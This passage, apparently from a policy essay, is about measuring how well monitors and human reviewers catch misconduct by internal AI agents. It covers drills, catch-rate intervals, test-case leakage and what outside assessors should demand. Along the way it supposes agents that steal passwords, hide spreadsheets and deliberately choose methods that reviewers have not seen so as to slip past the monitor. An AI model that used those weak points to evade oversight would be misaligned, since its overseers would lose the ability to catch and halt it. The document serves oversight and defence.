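The slowest drills matter more than the average. If nine drills take one minute each and a tenth, on a Saturday night, takes five hours, the average is 31 minutes. None of the ten took close to 31 minutes, and an agent that needs only two minutes to act would succeed on that Saturday night.

Discovering an incident can take much longer than a drill lasts. One of Anthropic's hacking incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic identified it only in August. An inserted test case that nobody had flagged after a month would have been a warning of such delays.

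Frequent drills can also lead staff to assume that a real alarm is another drill. OpenAI's staff let the June scanning continue after tracing it to a test. Halting the agent before checking whether an alarm is real also guards against this, and someone outside the response team can keep the list of drills from the team until it has halted the agent.

The agents must not see the test cases either, because a model that has learned from them would know which methods the reviewers are practised at finding. The Next Web reports that some of Anthropic's evaluations leaked into its training data.

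### What 36 catches in 40 cases shows

Suppose the company inserts 40 cases and its reviewers catch 36. The measured catch rate is 90%, but chance affects any result from 40 cases. With n cases and a measured rate r, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for the true rate of

[r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 36 out of 40, this is about 77% to 96%. More cases narrow the interval slowly:

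| Cases inserted | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36 | 77% to 96% |
| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% |
| 400 | 360 | 87% to 93% |

The company should plan for the lower end. In the earlier example, a 10% chance of being caught was enough to deter a model that would lose nine times what it could gain. To reach that 10%, the company would have to inspect 11% of cases if its true catch rate were 90%, or 13% if it were 77%.

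The total can also hide a weak point. The 36 catches might be all 30 cases of stolen passwords and only 6 of the 10 cases of hidden spreadsheets. An agent that knows this will use a spreadsheet, so the relevant rate is 60%, with an interval from 31% to 83%. The company therefore needs at least 40 cases of each kind of misconduct.

As with each step of a plan, the rate must cover everything from the event to the halt. If two monitors in sequence each forward 90% of the cases that reach them, reviewers recognise 80% of the cases they receive, and 75% of the halts come in time, the company stops only about 49% of attempts.

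### Misconduct that nobody has written a test for

The interval accounts for chance but assumes that future misconduct will resemble the test cases. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026) considers a monitor that developers must test before deployment, when they have no real examples of the agent's misconduct. The share of attacks the monitor appears to miss then depends on which attacks the evaluators choose.

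The detection rate measured in a test is likely to be too high for a model that invents new methods. Test writers can include only what they have thought of, and developers have usually adjusted the monitor until it catches those cases. Reviewers who practise on the test cases get better at finding the same things, but the T and O experiment suggests that this practice may not help with anything else. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tested AI reviewers of computer-chip designs, found that artificial faults had hidden the reviewers' tendency to miss bugs, and recommends using real bugs where possible.

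An adaptive model widens the gap between how often reviewers catch misconduct in tests and how often they catch it in practice. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of familiar misconduct and 40% of unfamiliar misconduct. If a model chose between the two at random, they would catch 65%. If it looked for a method they had never seen, they would catch 40%, while the company's tests, which use familiar misconduct, would still show 90%. Tests can also underestimate the detection rate when a model is clumsy, because its misconduct may be easier to spot than a carefully written test case.

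The company can get a more realistic catch rate by recording how many cases of each new type its reviewers catch the first time they see it, before anybody adjusts the monitor. It can also ask outsiders to write cases, reuse methods from published incidents, or have another model try to defeat the monitor. These rates are still only estimates of how often the company would catch methods its own agent might invent.

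Reviewers can also learn what normal work looks like. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* describes teaching novice screeners to recognise 14 kinds of permitted item instead of weapons. The screeners could then search effectively by looking for anything that did not belong. Reviewers of a billing agent could similarly train on hundreds of ordinary refunds.

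### What an outside assessor should look for

OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitors on artificial records of misconduct, but GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* concludes that outsiders cannot judge the monitoring from what the two companies publish. Anthropic, for example, reports how often its monitors flag the artificial attacks but not how many of the attacks reach a human reviewer. The two numbers can differ because later filters can discard a flagged record. GovAI knows of no other developer that has published anything about this kind of monitoring.

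GovAI recommends publishing the share of activity that monitors cover, the share of artificial attacks that reach a person, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection. It also wants the attacks to be realistic. Together with the evidence from drills, this gives an assessor a list of things to ask for:

| Subject | Sign of a sound arrangement | Sign of an unsound one |
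|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A figure for each kind of use, with every exemption listed | One overall figure, or "most" |
| Alarms and decoys | A dated record of drills on every route | Alarms that have never sounded and that nobody has tested |
| Catch rate | Share of inserted cases that ended in a timely halt, by type, with intervals | Share that the first monitor flagged |
| Speed | The slowest drills, including weekends | An average from office hours |
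| Test cases | New types from people who did not build the monitor | The cases used to adjust the monitor |
| Failures | Failed drills, repairs and successful retests | No failures at all |

Anthropic has made progress on the first of these standards but has not yet given outsiders enough information to judge whether it meets it. It has extended its monitoring to most other internal work by its advanced agents, but an assessor would want to know what remains exempt, as the contractor platforms were.

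Access to confidential documents helps reviewers. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, for example, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses its evidence and reasoning. But documents cannot reveal a fault that their writers do not know about. Anthropic's first general risk report, in February 2026, did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk, although the classifiers there were off at the time.

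An assessor should therefore also run tests without warning, as the inspector general did at airports. The assessor could choose a decoy from the company's list, pick the hour and measure how long the halt takes. It could then insert cases that nobody at the company has seen. The assessor can publish the results but should keep the cases secret, because future models will learn from whatever it publishes. If a company catches all its own cases but only half of the assessor's, its own tests are too easy.
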